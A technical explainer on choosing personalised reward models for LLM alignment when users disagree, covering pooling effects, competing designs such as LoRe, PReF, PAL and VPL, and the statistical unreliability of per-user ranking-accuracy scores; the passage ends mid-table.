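# Choosing a reward model for personalised alignment when users disagree

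## What is a personalised reward model, and when must someone choose between them?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to reflect how much people would like that answer. Chatbot developers use these numbers to push a language model towards answers that people prefer. A personalised reward model's number is meant to reflect how much a particular user would like the answer, so the same answer can get different numbers for different users. Researchers have published more than ten ways of building one since 2024. To show that a new method is better than others, they usually count how often each model gives the higher number to the answer that a user preferred.

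A disagreement between two users shows why someone might want a personalised reward model. Suppose both ask a language model to draft a note declining an invitation, and it writes a formal version and a casual one. User A prefers the formal note and user B the casual one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a similar formal-versus-casual example to explain why a reward model trained on everyone's choices together gives the two answers about the same score.

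Each choice leaves behind a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one a given user preferred. To get from pairs to scores, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

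Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, and a choice gives little information about how strongly the person preferred that answer. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that learned rewards can therefore have very different scales for different users.

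If $d$ is the formal note's score minus the casual note's, the formula gives A's choice probability $\sigma(d)$ and B's probability $\sigma(-d)$. Training on A alone pushes $d$ up, and training on B alone pushes it down. Training on both maximises the product of the two probabilities, which peaks at $d = 0$. The two notes then get the same score, so the model is useless to both users even though it fits the data as well as one score per answer allows.

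### What pooling does to disagreement

A shared reward model, also called a global or vanilla reward model, is a single model trained on all users' pooled data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that such a model reproduces vote shares on its training pairs. If 70% of annotators (the people who supply the choices) preferred the longer of two summaries, the model's probability for the longer one is 0.7. Suppose the majority always wants the longer summary and the minority never does, so that their true probabilities are 1 and 0. The model's probability is then off by 0.3 for the majority and by 0.7 for the minority, and the minority's error grows as the majority gets larger.

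The vote-share result takes each pair by itself. Once annotators compare many answers with one another, a single number per answer generally cannot match every vote share. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the model does instead: it ranks answers by their Borda count, after a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of an answer $a$ is its average chance of winning against the alternatives,

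$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$ in the whole population. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly across all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to take any shape. Under those conditions $a$ gets a higher score than $b$ exactly when its Borda count is higher.

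A Borda ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility, which is the average benefit of each answer across all users. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain ten, mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 units. But the trained reward model ranks answers that mention the grant lower, because 80% of users prefer answers that don't.

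The two rankings are guaranteed to coincide when disagreement behaves like random noise that is equally large for every answer, but not otherwise. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example in which most people favour the higher-utility answer in every pair, yet the learned ranking still differs from the ranking by average utility. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from anonymous choices alone. The Borda ranking can still be useful because it dampens extreme likes and dislikes. This hurts the low-income students, but it would also limit the influence of a small group with dangerous and very intense preferences.

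*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) suggests gauging the strength of annotators' preferences by recording how long they take to choose, because strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. The paper proves that, under a standard psychological model of decision-making, choices and response times together recover average utility, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. This would help the Pell Grant students but not A and B, whose preferences, if equally strong, would still average out to indifference.

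A and B need a system that can distinguish between them. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) quantify the benefit. Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer the other. A system that can't distinguish users can always give the popular answer, which fails 49% of users every time, or alternate in proportion to popularity, which fails everyone about half the time. Let $z_h$ be the probability that user $h$ prefers the first answer. Choosing the best single answer for all users succeeds with probability $\max(\mathbb{E}[z_h],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z_h])$, while choosing the best answer for each user succeeds with probability $\mathbb{E}[\max(z_h,\, 1-z_h)]$, which is never smaller. In the example, if each user always prefers the same answer, the probability of success rises from 51% to 100%. When all users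 agree, distinguishing them gains nothing, and Barreto and colleagues show that a model that does so may then need more training data to reach the same error.

### How the designs differ

Every design needs some information about the user. For most, this only requires labelling each preference pair with the person who made the choice. The designs differ mainly in how much users share with one another.

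The simplest approach trains a separate reward model for each user on only that user's preference pairs. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of eight methods, notes that this would in theory give the best possible personalisation if each user supplied enough data. Few users will, because the approach usually requires thousands of data points per user, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025).

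A less resource-intensive approach uses one network for everyone and gives it the user's identity as an input. The crudest version puts the user's ID before the prompt. Li and colleagues' P-RLHF learns a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents a person, and feeds it to the network before the prompt. In one variant, a user's embedding is $e_u = e_0 + o_u$, where $e_0$ captures what users have in common and $o_u$ is a personal offset. In another, each embedding is a weighted mix of a few cluster centres. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors on the same preference pairs, one from predicting choices with the personal embedding and one from using $e_0$ alone, so that $e_0$ is a sensible default for new users. Li and colleagues built this for the language model that writes the answers, and Dong and colleagues applied the same idea to a reward model, which then computes a score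 $r(x,y,u)$.

LoRe and PReF rest on the assumption that people's tastes, however varied, combine a small number of ingredients. Both methods score an answer as a weighted sum of base rewards:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

All users share the base functions $\phi_j$, and each user has a personal set of weights $w_{u,j}$. Training learns both the functions and the weights from the labelled pairs, without anyone deciding in advance that a function stands for, say, politeness or brevity. For a new user, the functions stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. PReF, from Shenfeld and colleagues, fits the weights by asking the user 10 to 20 questions, each chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty about them. Barreto and colleagues propose a model of the same linear form.

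*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, while PReF allows negative weights. PReF can therefore represent both A and B with a single base function for formality, using a positive weight for A and a negative one for B, whereas LoRe needs one function that rewards formality and another that rewards its absence. However, fitting PReF's functions and weights together is unstable, so Shenfeld and colleagues start by factorising the table of users against answer pairs, which works only if many users have judged the same pairs.

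PAL, from Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, replaces the sum with a distance. Each user has an ideal point $a_u$ in a space of possible answers, and the nearer an answer lies to that point, the better:

$$r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u)\rVert^2$$

The learned function $f$ maps into a space where distance reflects preference. Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so in their notation a lower "reward" is better. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototype points that all users share, so again only a few weights must be fitted for a new user. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, since the same person may want a formal letter and a casual joke.

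Variational preference learning (VPL), developed by Poddar and colleagues, uses two networks. The first, the encoder, takes a few of a user's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden variable $z$, a compact code for that user's tastes. The second computes the reward $r(x,y,z)$. Because the encoder outputs a distribution instead of a single guess, the system can measure uncertainty about a user and use it to choose the next question. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when comparisons are sparse and the second network is very flexible, training can produce a model that doesn't use $z$ and so gives all users the same reward function.

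Personalised DPO does without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model straight from preference pairs, and the personalised form, again from Li and colleagues, adds the user embedding. A reward still exists implicitly, as the amount by which training has raised an answer's probability:

$$r_u(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

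Here $\pi_u$ is the language model with user $u$'s embedding attached, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Li and colleagues tested the method on ten annotators whose choices they had overwritten by rule, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Ordinary DPO on the pooled data lengthened everyone's summaries. The personalised version wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, and it does satisfy the simulated preference, but a real person who likes brevity would presumably not want an empty summary.

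*One Adapts to Any* (2026) treats personalisation as learning to learn. It trains a starting point from which a reward model can adapt to a new user in a few steps. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a language model to turn signals about a user into a written persona and a scoring rubric, and then to grade answers against them.

### Three ways to use the score

A score changes nothing until something acts on it. The classical route is reinforcement learning, which alters the policy, the language model that writes the answers. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

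$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0\big),$$

the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Best-of-N leaves the policy as it is. It samples N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Reward-guided decoding also leaves the policy untouched but intervenes while the text is being written. The standard form is ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, devised for shared reward models. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step ARGS takes the $k$ tokens that the policy considers most likely and adds a reward term to each. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, write the personalised version as

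$$\mathrm{score}(v) = \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ is a candidate token, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. In the greedy version, the token with the highest total goes into the text and the process repeats. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and Khanov and colleagues found that too high a setting makes the text less coherent. The price is $k$ extra reward calculations for every token; their main experiments used $k = 10$.

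Hardly anyone considers it practical to train a separate policy for each user with reinforcement learning, the most obvious way to personalise. Khanov and colleagues note that the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is resource-intensive and unstable, and that developers must repeat it whenever the reward model changes. A personalised reward changes with every user, and again whenever a user's tastes shift. The operator would also have to store each user's policy, or at least a set of add-on weights, and load it on demand. Rezk and colleagues estimate that this approach takes orders of magnitude more computing power than steering one shared policy as it generates text. Bose and colleagues observe that when users differ by continuous weights, as in LoRe, the number of possible policies is infinite.

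These objections apply to separately trained policies. They have less force against a single policy that takes the user's code or embedding as an input, which is what Poddar and colleagues and Li and colleagues use. Best-of-N avoids training, but the system must write N answers to deliver one, and Rezk and colleagues reject it for personalised text because users would wait too long. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test suite for personalised reward models, treats best-of-N and PPO as the downstream uses in which a good test should predict performance. This disagreement matters when choosing a reward model because in best-of-N the model scores finished answers, like those in its training pairs, while in reward-guided decoding it scores fragments.

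### Ranking accuracy, and the decisions that rest on it

The usual yardstick is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. "Held-out" means that the model did not train on them. For user $u$ with a held-out set $D_u$ it is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_u = \frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\,\in\,D_u} \mathbb{1}\big[\,r_u(x,y^+) > r_u(x,y^-)\,\big],$$

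where $y^+$ is the answer the user preferred, $y^-$ is the one the user rejected, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model that gets 14 of 20 pairs right scores 70%, and a coin would score about 50%. The measure gives a hair's-breadth win the same credit as a landslide, and computing it involves no new text, so a high score may not predict what the policy will write.

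Published figures normally average this accuracy over many users. Accuracy on seen users covers people whose other choices were in the training data. Accuracy on unseen users covers newcomers, for whom researchers fit the personal part of the model to some of each person's pairs and test it on the rest. The two can differ a great deal. The published version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain over the previous best method of 1.7% for seen users and 36% for unseen users on the same dataset.

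People use ranking accuracy to make three decisions that are easily confused. One is which method to adopt for everyone. A company building a writing assistant might have to choose between LoRe, PAL and VPL before it has any users, so it needs evidence that holds across datasets. Such evidence is hard to find. When Rezk and colleagues retrained the published methods under common conditions, PAL ranked 87% of pairs correctly on one dataset and 54% on another.

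A team must also choose which checkpoint (a saved result of a training run) to deploy. Even a team that has settled on LoRe will train it several times, with different random seeds, numbers of base functions and other settings, and must pick one of the results. This choice can matter as much as the choice of method. In one experiment by Rezk and colleagues, LoRe averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 8 points across seeds.

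The last choice is which model to give one user. B may be better off with VPL or the shared model, even if LoRe does best on average. Averages over other people are weak evidence about B, and B's own record may be short. In one dataset, the new users Rezk and colleagues studied had each supplied an average of 14.5 preference pairs for both fitting and testing.

### The datasets behind the numbers

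Much of the evidence on all three decisions comes from four sources of data.

- TL;DR contains Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and the worker ID of the annotator who chose between them.
- PRISM records 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 participants from 75 countries, along with their ratings and what they said about themselves.
- Personal-LLM has no human users: eight existing reward models, and blends of them, play the part of people with different tastes.
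- LaMP is a collection of personalised writing tasks. Rezk and colleagues turned one of them, in which researchers' abstracts come with the titles the researchers wrote, into preference pairs and named the result Pref-LaMP. The preferred answer is the author's own title and the rejected one belongs to a similar paper.

How much the users in a dataset disagree limits what personalisation could achieve on it. Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in two of the four datasets. The five busiest TL;DR annotators disagreed to some extent on 49% of pairs, and each sided with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Personal-LLM's simulated users disagreed to some extent on 87% of pairs, and their individual rates of agreement with the majority ranged from 33% to 93%. Dong and colleagues class anyone who agrees with the majority less than 50% of the time as a minority user. Their TL;DR sample contains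 no such users, so it offers little evidence of whether a method serves them well.

A PReF accuracy figure from the simulated version of PRISM is not comparable with another method's figure from the original, although both datasets are called PRISM. Participants in the original mostly held their own conversations, so few of them judged the same pair of answers. PReF's starting step requires that overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, play the participants and choose for them. Rezk and colleagues counted 90,450 choices in the simulated data, with exactly 50 simulated users for every pair. From the real conversations they extracted about 27,000 choices, with no systematic overlap between users.

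## How reliable is a held-out accuracy score for a single user?

Suppose a team must choose between two reward models for user B, the one who likes casual notes, and has held out 15 of B's preference pairs for testing. One model ranks 11 pairs correctly and the other 9, so their ranking accuracies are 73% and 60%. But the team wants to know how often each model will predict B's future choices correctly, and 15 pairs are a small sample for estimating that.

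If a model is right about a user with probability $p$, and each of $n$ test pairs is an independent trial, the score has a standard error (its typical distance from $p$) of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true accuracy of 70% and 15 pairs, the standard error is 11.8 percentage points. About 95% of such scores would fall between 47% and 93%. One time in twenty, the model would get fewer than half the pairs right and appear worse than random guessing.

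If a second model has a true accuracy of 65% for B, and the two models make their mistakes independently, the second model scores higher in 31% of such tests and ties in another 15%. A team that breaks ties with a coin toss would pick the worse model about 39% of the time. To meet the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the team would need about 1,370 test pairs for each model. Just picking the better model 95% of the time would still take about 470 pairs for each.

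Large differences are easier to detect. If one model's true accuracy is 70% and the other's is 40%, a 15-pair test picks the wrong one only about 4% of the time. So a short test can screen out a model that is wrong about B's preferences more often than right, but it can't reliably detect the differences of a few points that separate most published methods.

These calculations overstate how reliable a score is on real data, because one person's pairs are rarely independent. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to their opening prompt. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) paired each answer with every other, so one prompt can yield six pairs. Their median PRISM user has 22 pairs but only 5 conversations. If a user wanted short answers on one topic, several of those pairs may reflect that same preference.

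### Choosing the winner inflates its score

The more candidates a team tests, the more the best score overstates that model's accuracy. Suppose the team trains eight reward models, each with a true accuracy of 70% for user B, and keeps the one that scores highest on B's 15 pairs. If the models' errors are independent, the winner's score will average about 86%, although its accuracy on new pairs would still average 70%.

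All eight are equally good, so keeping any of them does no harm. But the team will be misled if it treats 86% as the winner's true accuracy, or compares it with a score that involved no such selection. A shared reward model with a true accuracy of 75% would serve B better than any of the eight, yet if the team tests it once on 15 pairs, there is a 72% chance that it will score below the winner.

The inflation is smaller when candidates share many of their errors, as checkpoints of one method probably do. Scoring the winner again on pairs that were not used to choose it removes the inflation. Ryan and colleagues applied the same idea to users, tuning each method on one group of people and reporting its accuracy on another. *One Adapts to Any* chose the number of training epochs (passes through the data) by held-out evaluation on each dataset. If that evaluation used the same pairs as the final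 scores, selection may explain part of its method's one-point lead over the shared model on PRISM. For B alone, the pairs for a second test would have to come from the same 15, leaving fewer for the first.

### Pairing and pooling

A team can get more from its pairs by testing both models on the same ones and looking at where they disagree. Let $b$ be the share of pairs that only the first model gets right and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. The difference between their scores is $b-c$, with a standard error of

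$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the comparison. If models with accuracies of 70% and 65% make independent errors, they disagree on 44% of pairs. Two models trained on the same data probably disagree less. If they disagree on only 15%, about 460 pairs would meet the usual standard, a third of the earlier number. But with 15 pairs, the models would disagree on only about two, and the team would pick the worse model about 32% of the time.

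The other remedy is to average over many users. Barreto and colleagues worked out how far a model's error on a sample can stray from its error in the whole population when $m$ users supply $n$ pairs each. Their bound depends on two quantities that also determine the variance of an average accuracy score:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

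Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variation from pair to pair for the same user, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variation in average accuracy from one user to another. Adding users shrinks both terms. Adding pairs per user shrinks only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term, so with a fixed number of users, some error remains however many pairs each of them supplies. For a fixed total number of pairs, the bound is therefore tightest when each pair comes from a different user.

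In a human study by Shenfeld and colleagues, 28 volunteers each made 15 test choices between a personalised answer and an ordinary one from GPT-4o. The personalised answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The interval would have been about half as wide if all 420 choices had been independent. The extra width suggests that some volunteers gained far more from personalisation than others.

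Even a score pooled across users can be imprecise. Ryan and colleagues report 95% intervals wider than ±5 points for their trained reward models on conversations from 89 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. The intervals are narrower than ±2 points for 378 PRISM users.

Pooling also loses information specific to B. An average over a thousand users can help a team choose a method to adopt or a checkpoint to deploy, but the models may rank in the opposite order for B. A compromise is to pull each user's score towards the average, more strongly when the user has few pairs. Suppose the average accuracy is 70%, users' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model ranks 8 of B's 15 pairs correctly, or 53%. The best estimate for B is then about 63%. This adjustment reduces the average error across users, but it assumes that B is probably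 like everyone else, which is the wrong assumption for a minority user.

### One test pair per user

Published averages can be based on few choices. In the main PRISM results of Rezk and colleagues, each of 139 new users contributes a single test pair. The same experiment also measured how well each model ranked answers when combined with the policy, which took too much computation to run on the full test set. An appendix gives the reward models' accuracy on the full set.

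| Reward model | One pair per user (%) | Full test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 77.9 | 64.5 |
| PReF | 74.3 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 70.7 | 62.5 |
| VPL | 68.4 | 60.3 |
| LoRe, alternating version | 67.2 | 60.3 |
| LoRe | 66.0 | 56.5 |
| Shared, reward averaged over tokens | 62.1 | 59.2 |
| Small network per user, averaged version | 60.4 | 49.1 |
| Small network per user | 52.8 | 49.7 |

Every model scores lower on the full set, and the shared model loses 13 points. Barreto and colleagues' analysis supports using one pair per user when there are only 139 pairs, but a sample that small has a standard error of about 4 points. All the models were tested on the same pairs, so an easy batch would have raised every model's score.

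Still, a 13-point drop is more than three standard errors, and chance alone would seldom produce it. The 139 pairs may have been systematically easier. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the original participants, explains that people compared answers from different chatbots in the opening turn, but two answers from the same chatbot in later turns. Opening-turn pairs are presumably easier to rank, so a subset with more of them would raise everyone's score. This is a guess, as Rezk and colleagues don't explain the drop.

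The models' ranking changes less between the two columns than their scores do. The shared model, PReF and PAL take the first three places in both, and below them only neighbours swap. But the shared model's lead over PReF halves, from 3.6 points to 1.8. The 139 users supplied about 2,000 pairs in total, and some were used for fitting. If 1,000 remained for testing and the two models' predictions differed on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points. A lead of 1.8 points is therefore weak evidence that the shared model is better than PReF. Its 8-point lead over the basic version of LoRe is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

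Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small for modelling individual annotators, and the number of examples per user supports this view. When Bose and colleagues split each person's conversations in half, they had fewer than four examples per user for training. An accuracy score from four test pairs would have a standard error of 23 points. TL;DR has far more data per person. The 40 annotators Bose and colleagues kept averaged about 4,000 pairs each, and a test on half of those has a standard error of about one point. Individual scores are therefore precise for a few people who judged summaries in bulk, but those people poorly represent the ordinary users of a writing assistant.

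### One dataset name, several datasets

The way researchers prepare PRISM can matter more than sampling error. Four groups have tested some of the same methods on it, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Reward model | Bose and colleagues | *One Adapts to Any* | Ryan and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 62.5 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| VPL | 61.4 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
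| PAL | 64.9 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.0 | not tested | 56.5 |

The first two columns average over seen and unseen users, and the other two cover only unseen users. The shared model's score varies by two points across the four columns. The scores for VPL and PAL vary far more, and which of the two scores higher depends on the paper.

Some of this comes from how the experiments were set up. Ryan and colleagues kept only prompts that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. They also trained the shared model on the unfiltered data, so it had more training data than VPL and PAL. Rezk and colleagues trained LoRe without the ready-made reward model it normally starts from, so their 56.5% does not come from a faithful replication.

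The conflicting results for LoRe are harder to explain. Bose and colleagues, who developed it, found that it scored 8.5 points higher than the shared model, with a standard deviation of about one point across 20 random divisions of the users. *One Adapts to Any* repeated the test under nearly the same conditions: the same rule for excluding users, about 1,290 people, 20 random divisions and features from the same family of pretrained reward models. In that test, LoRe scored 1.4 points lower than the shared model.

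Rezk and colleagues state that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce the published PRISM results, and they blame a known problem in how the dataset was prepared. Bose and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. PAL's accuracy for seen users also differs between the two papers (70.8% and 61.7%), which suggests that the problem lies more in the data than in LoRe itself.

A team should not choose LoRe because of the 71% until someone reproduces that figure. The method has better support on TL;DR, where all three groups that tested it found that it outperformed the shared model. The margin ranges from half a point in *One Adapts to Any* to nearly nine points in Rezk and colleagues' experiment.

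### Simulated users

PReF's published PRISM results have a different problem, because GPT-4o-mini made the choices. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a large human dataset with enough overlap between users is an important goal for future work.

The simulated data is much easier for a personalised reward model than real conversations are. Rezk and colleagues counted 1,200 simulated users and 1,809 answer pairs, which gives each user about 75 choices, several times as many as a typical participant supplied. The overlap between users also makes the data nearly ideal for PReF's factorisation step. The simulator ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, so the simulated users are probably more consistent than people.

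PReF beat the shared model by 10 to 15% on a related measure of ranking on this data, for new users who had answered fewer than ten questions. But Rezk and colleagues' modified version finished slightly behind the shared model on real PRISM choices.

Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulation can replace real users. They brought back 530 PRISM participants, who talked to four models without knowing which was which and then ranked them. They also gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the same conversations. Averaged over all participants, the model strengths based on GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.99 with those based on the human rankings, although a high correlation is easier to reach with only four models.

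The match was much poorer for individuals. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and predictions from the participant's own ratings in the same session were right 69% of the time. When the simulated users held their own conversations instead of reading the human ones, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 32%.

GPT-4o also reversed the top two models when it ranked the human conversations. The human participants slightly favoured a personalised model with user embeddings over one that had learned from everyone's pooled preferences, while GPT-4o ranked the pooled model higher. So simulated users may be good enough to identify a bad model, but a small advantage for personalisation among them is weak evidence of what real people prefer.

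### Variation between training runs

Training also adds randomness, because the random seed sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs of the same method on the same data can therefore produce different reward models. Papers often report the resulting spread in accuracy after a ± sign, and readers can mistake it for the total uncertainty.

In Rezk and colleagues' main PRISM results, PAL scores 70.7 ± 0.4. The 0.4 is the standard deviation across seeds, and every run was tested on the same 139 pairs, so it doesn't show whether those pairs are typical. PAL's score on the full test set is 8 points lower, a difference of about twenty times that standard deviation. In other papers, the ± covers different sources of variation: random divisions of the users in Bose and colleagues' paper, and resampling of the test data in Ryan and colleagues'. None of these would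 reveal a mistake in preparing the dataset.

A small test set can also exaggerate the differences between seeds. Basic LoRe's spread on PRISM falls from 4.6 points on the 139 pairs to 0.15 on the full test set, and the shared model's spread falls from 3.6 points to 0.4. VPL's spread stays near 3 points, so its training is probably unstable.

Some methods' scores vary little between seeds on one dataset and a lot on another. PReF's spread is 0.6 points on the full PRISM test and 8 points on TL;DR. Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that PReF's results varied much more between seeds when they replaced its factorisation step with a random start, especially for new users. LoRe's 8-point spread, mentioned earlier, came from the basic version on Pref-LaMP. Another version, which has more base functions and alternates between updating them and the user weights, has a spread of half a point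 there and an average 19 points higher. A team that compared one run of each method could therefore mistake a lucky seed, or a better training recipe, for a better design.

These spreads describe averages over many users. B's score may change more from run to run, because one person's gain and another's loss cancel out in an average. The team can reduce the uncertainty from this variation by training each method several times, which takes more computing time but no extra pairs from B. To reduce the sampling error in B's score, the team needs more choices from B.

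## Does a more accurate reward model produce text closer to what the user wants?

A team that picks a reward model by ranking accuracy assumes that the most accurate model will also lead the policy to write the best text. Rezk and colleagues tested this assumption for personalised reward models in a paper posted in December 2025 and revised in January 2026. They found almost no relation between how well a model ranked held-out pairs and how closely the resulting text matched what users had written themselves.

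This comparison is a good reason not to rely on ranking accuracy alone. It is weaker evidence that ranking accuracy is useless, because it covers only eight or nine methods, small reward models and one short writing task. Some of the published figures also suggest that several reward models barely changed the policy's wording, in which case their accuracy could hardly have mattered.

### The experiment

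Rezk and colleagues trained the main published designs under the same conditions: VPL, PAL, PReF, two versions of LoRe, and two versions of a simple baseline that gives each user a small network (MPU). For comparison, they trained two shared reward models, a standard one that scores an answer from its last token and another that averages a score over all the tokens. They also included GenARM, a shared reward model designed to score one token at a time, and personalised DPO, which trains the policy directly.

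| Dataset | Training users (pairs each) | New users (pairs each) | Reward model's parameters | Policies' parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) | 135 million | 135 million to 1.7 billion |
| PRISM | 1,232 (22) | 139 (14.5) | 0.5 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 (49) | 126 (49) | 0.5 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |

PReF compares two answers, but decoding requires a score for a single unfinished answer, so Rezk and colleagues rewrote PReF to score answers one at a time. PAL does not support reward-guided decoding, so they left it out of the tests after ranking, although it had the highest ranking accuracy on TL;DR (87%).

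The study uses the reward models only for reward-guided decoding, so its results don't cover best-of-N or reinforcement learning, the uses that *Personalized RewardBench* examines.

### Policy accuracy

Reward-guided decoding adds the reward to the policy's own log-probabilities, and the policy may favour the answer that the user dislikes. Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy to check whether the combined score still ranks pairs correctly. For user $u$ it is

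$$\mathrm{PolAcc}_u = \frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\,\in\,D_u} \mathbb{1}\big[\,s_u(x,y^+) > s_u(x,y^-)\,\big],$$

which is ranking accuracy with the combined score $s_u$ in place of the reward $r_u$. The policy's contribution to $s_u$ is its average log-probability per token,

$$s_0(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|},$$

and the reward, multiplied by the weight $\lambda$, comes on top. Dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ prevents long answers from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens.

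Suppose the policy gives the formal note an average log-probability of −1.0 and the casual note −1.6. User B's reward model gives the formal note 0 and the casual note 1, so it ranks the pair correctly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined scores are −1.0 and −1.1, so the formal note scores higher, but with $\lambda = 1$ they are −1.0 and −0.6, so the casual note does.

So the size of the reward matters as well as its order, and ranking accuracy measures only the order. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that even a user's true preferences may not be the best reward. In their example, a policy answers a political question with a left-leaning text 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Maximising reward with a penalty for drifting from the original policy $\pi_0$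 gives a new policy proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and the user's true values as the reward, the chance of a neutral answer is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{2}}{0.9\,e^{1} + 0.1\,e^{2}} \approx 0.23,$$

and the user's average value is 1.23. An exaggerated reward of 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one raises that chance to 69% and the average value to 1.69. Both reward models have a ranking accuracy of 100%.

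Wang and colleagues also prove that when the reward has a fixed maximum, the best reward gives that maximum to every answer above a threshold and zero to every answer below it. The threshold depends on the prompt. All answers on the same side of the threshold are tied, and ranking accuracy counts ties as errors, so the reward that steers the policy best could have low ranking accuracy.

A larger $\lambda$ would also have helped in the political example. Rezk and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ separately for each trained model, because even models from the same method can produce rewards of very different magnitudes. On TL;DR and PRISM, they chose the weight that gave the highest policy accuracy on held-out pairs from the training users. They acknowledge that policy accuracy only tests the ranking of finished answers from a dataset and doesn't measure what the policy writes.

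### From ranking accuracy to policy accuracy

On TL;DR, most reward models ranked pairs much less well once Rezk and colleagues added the policy's probabilities.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy, 135M policy (%) | 360M policy (%) | 1.7B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
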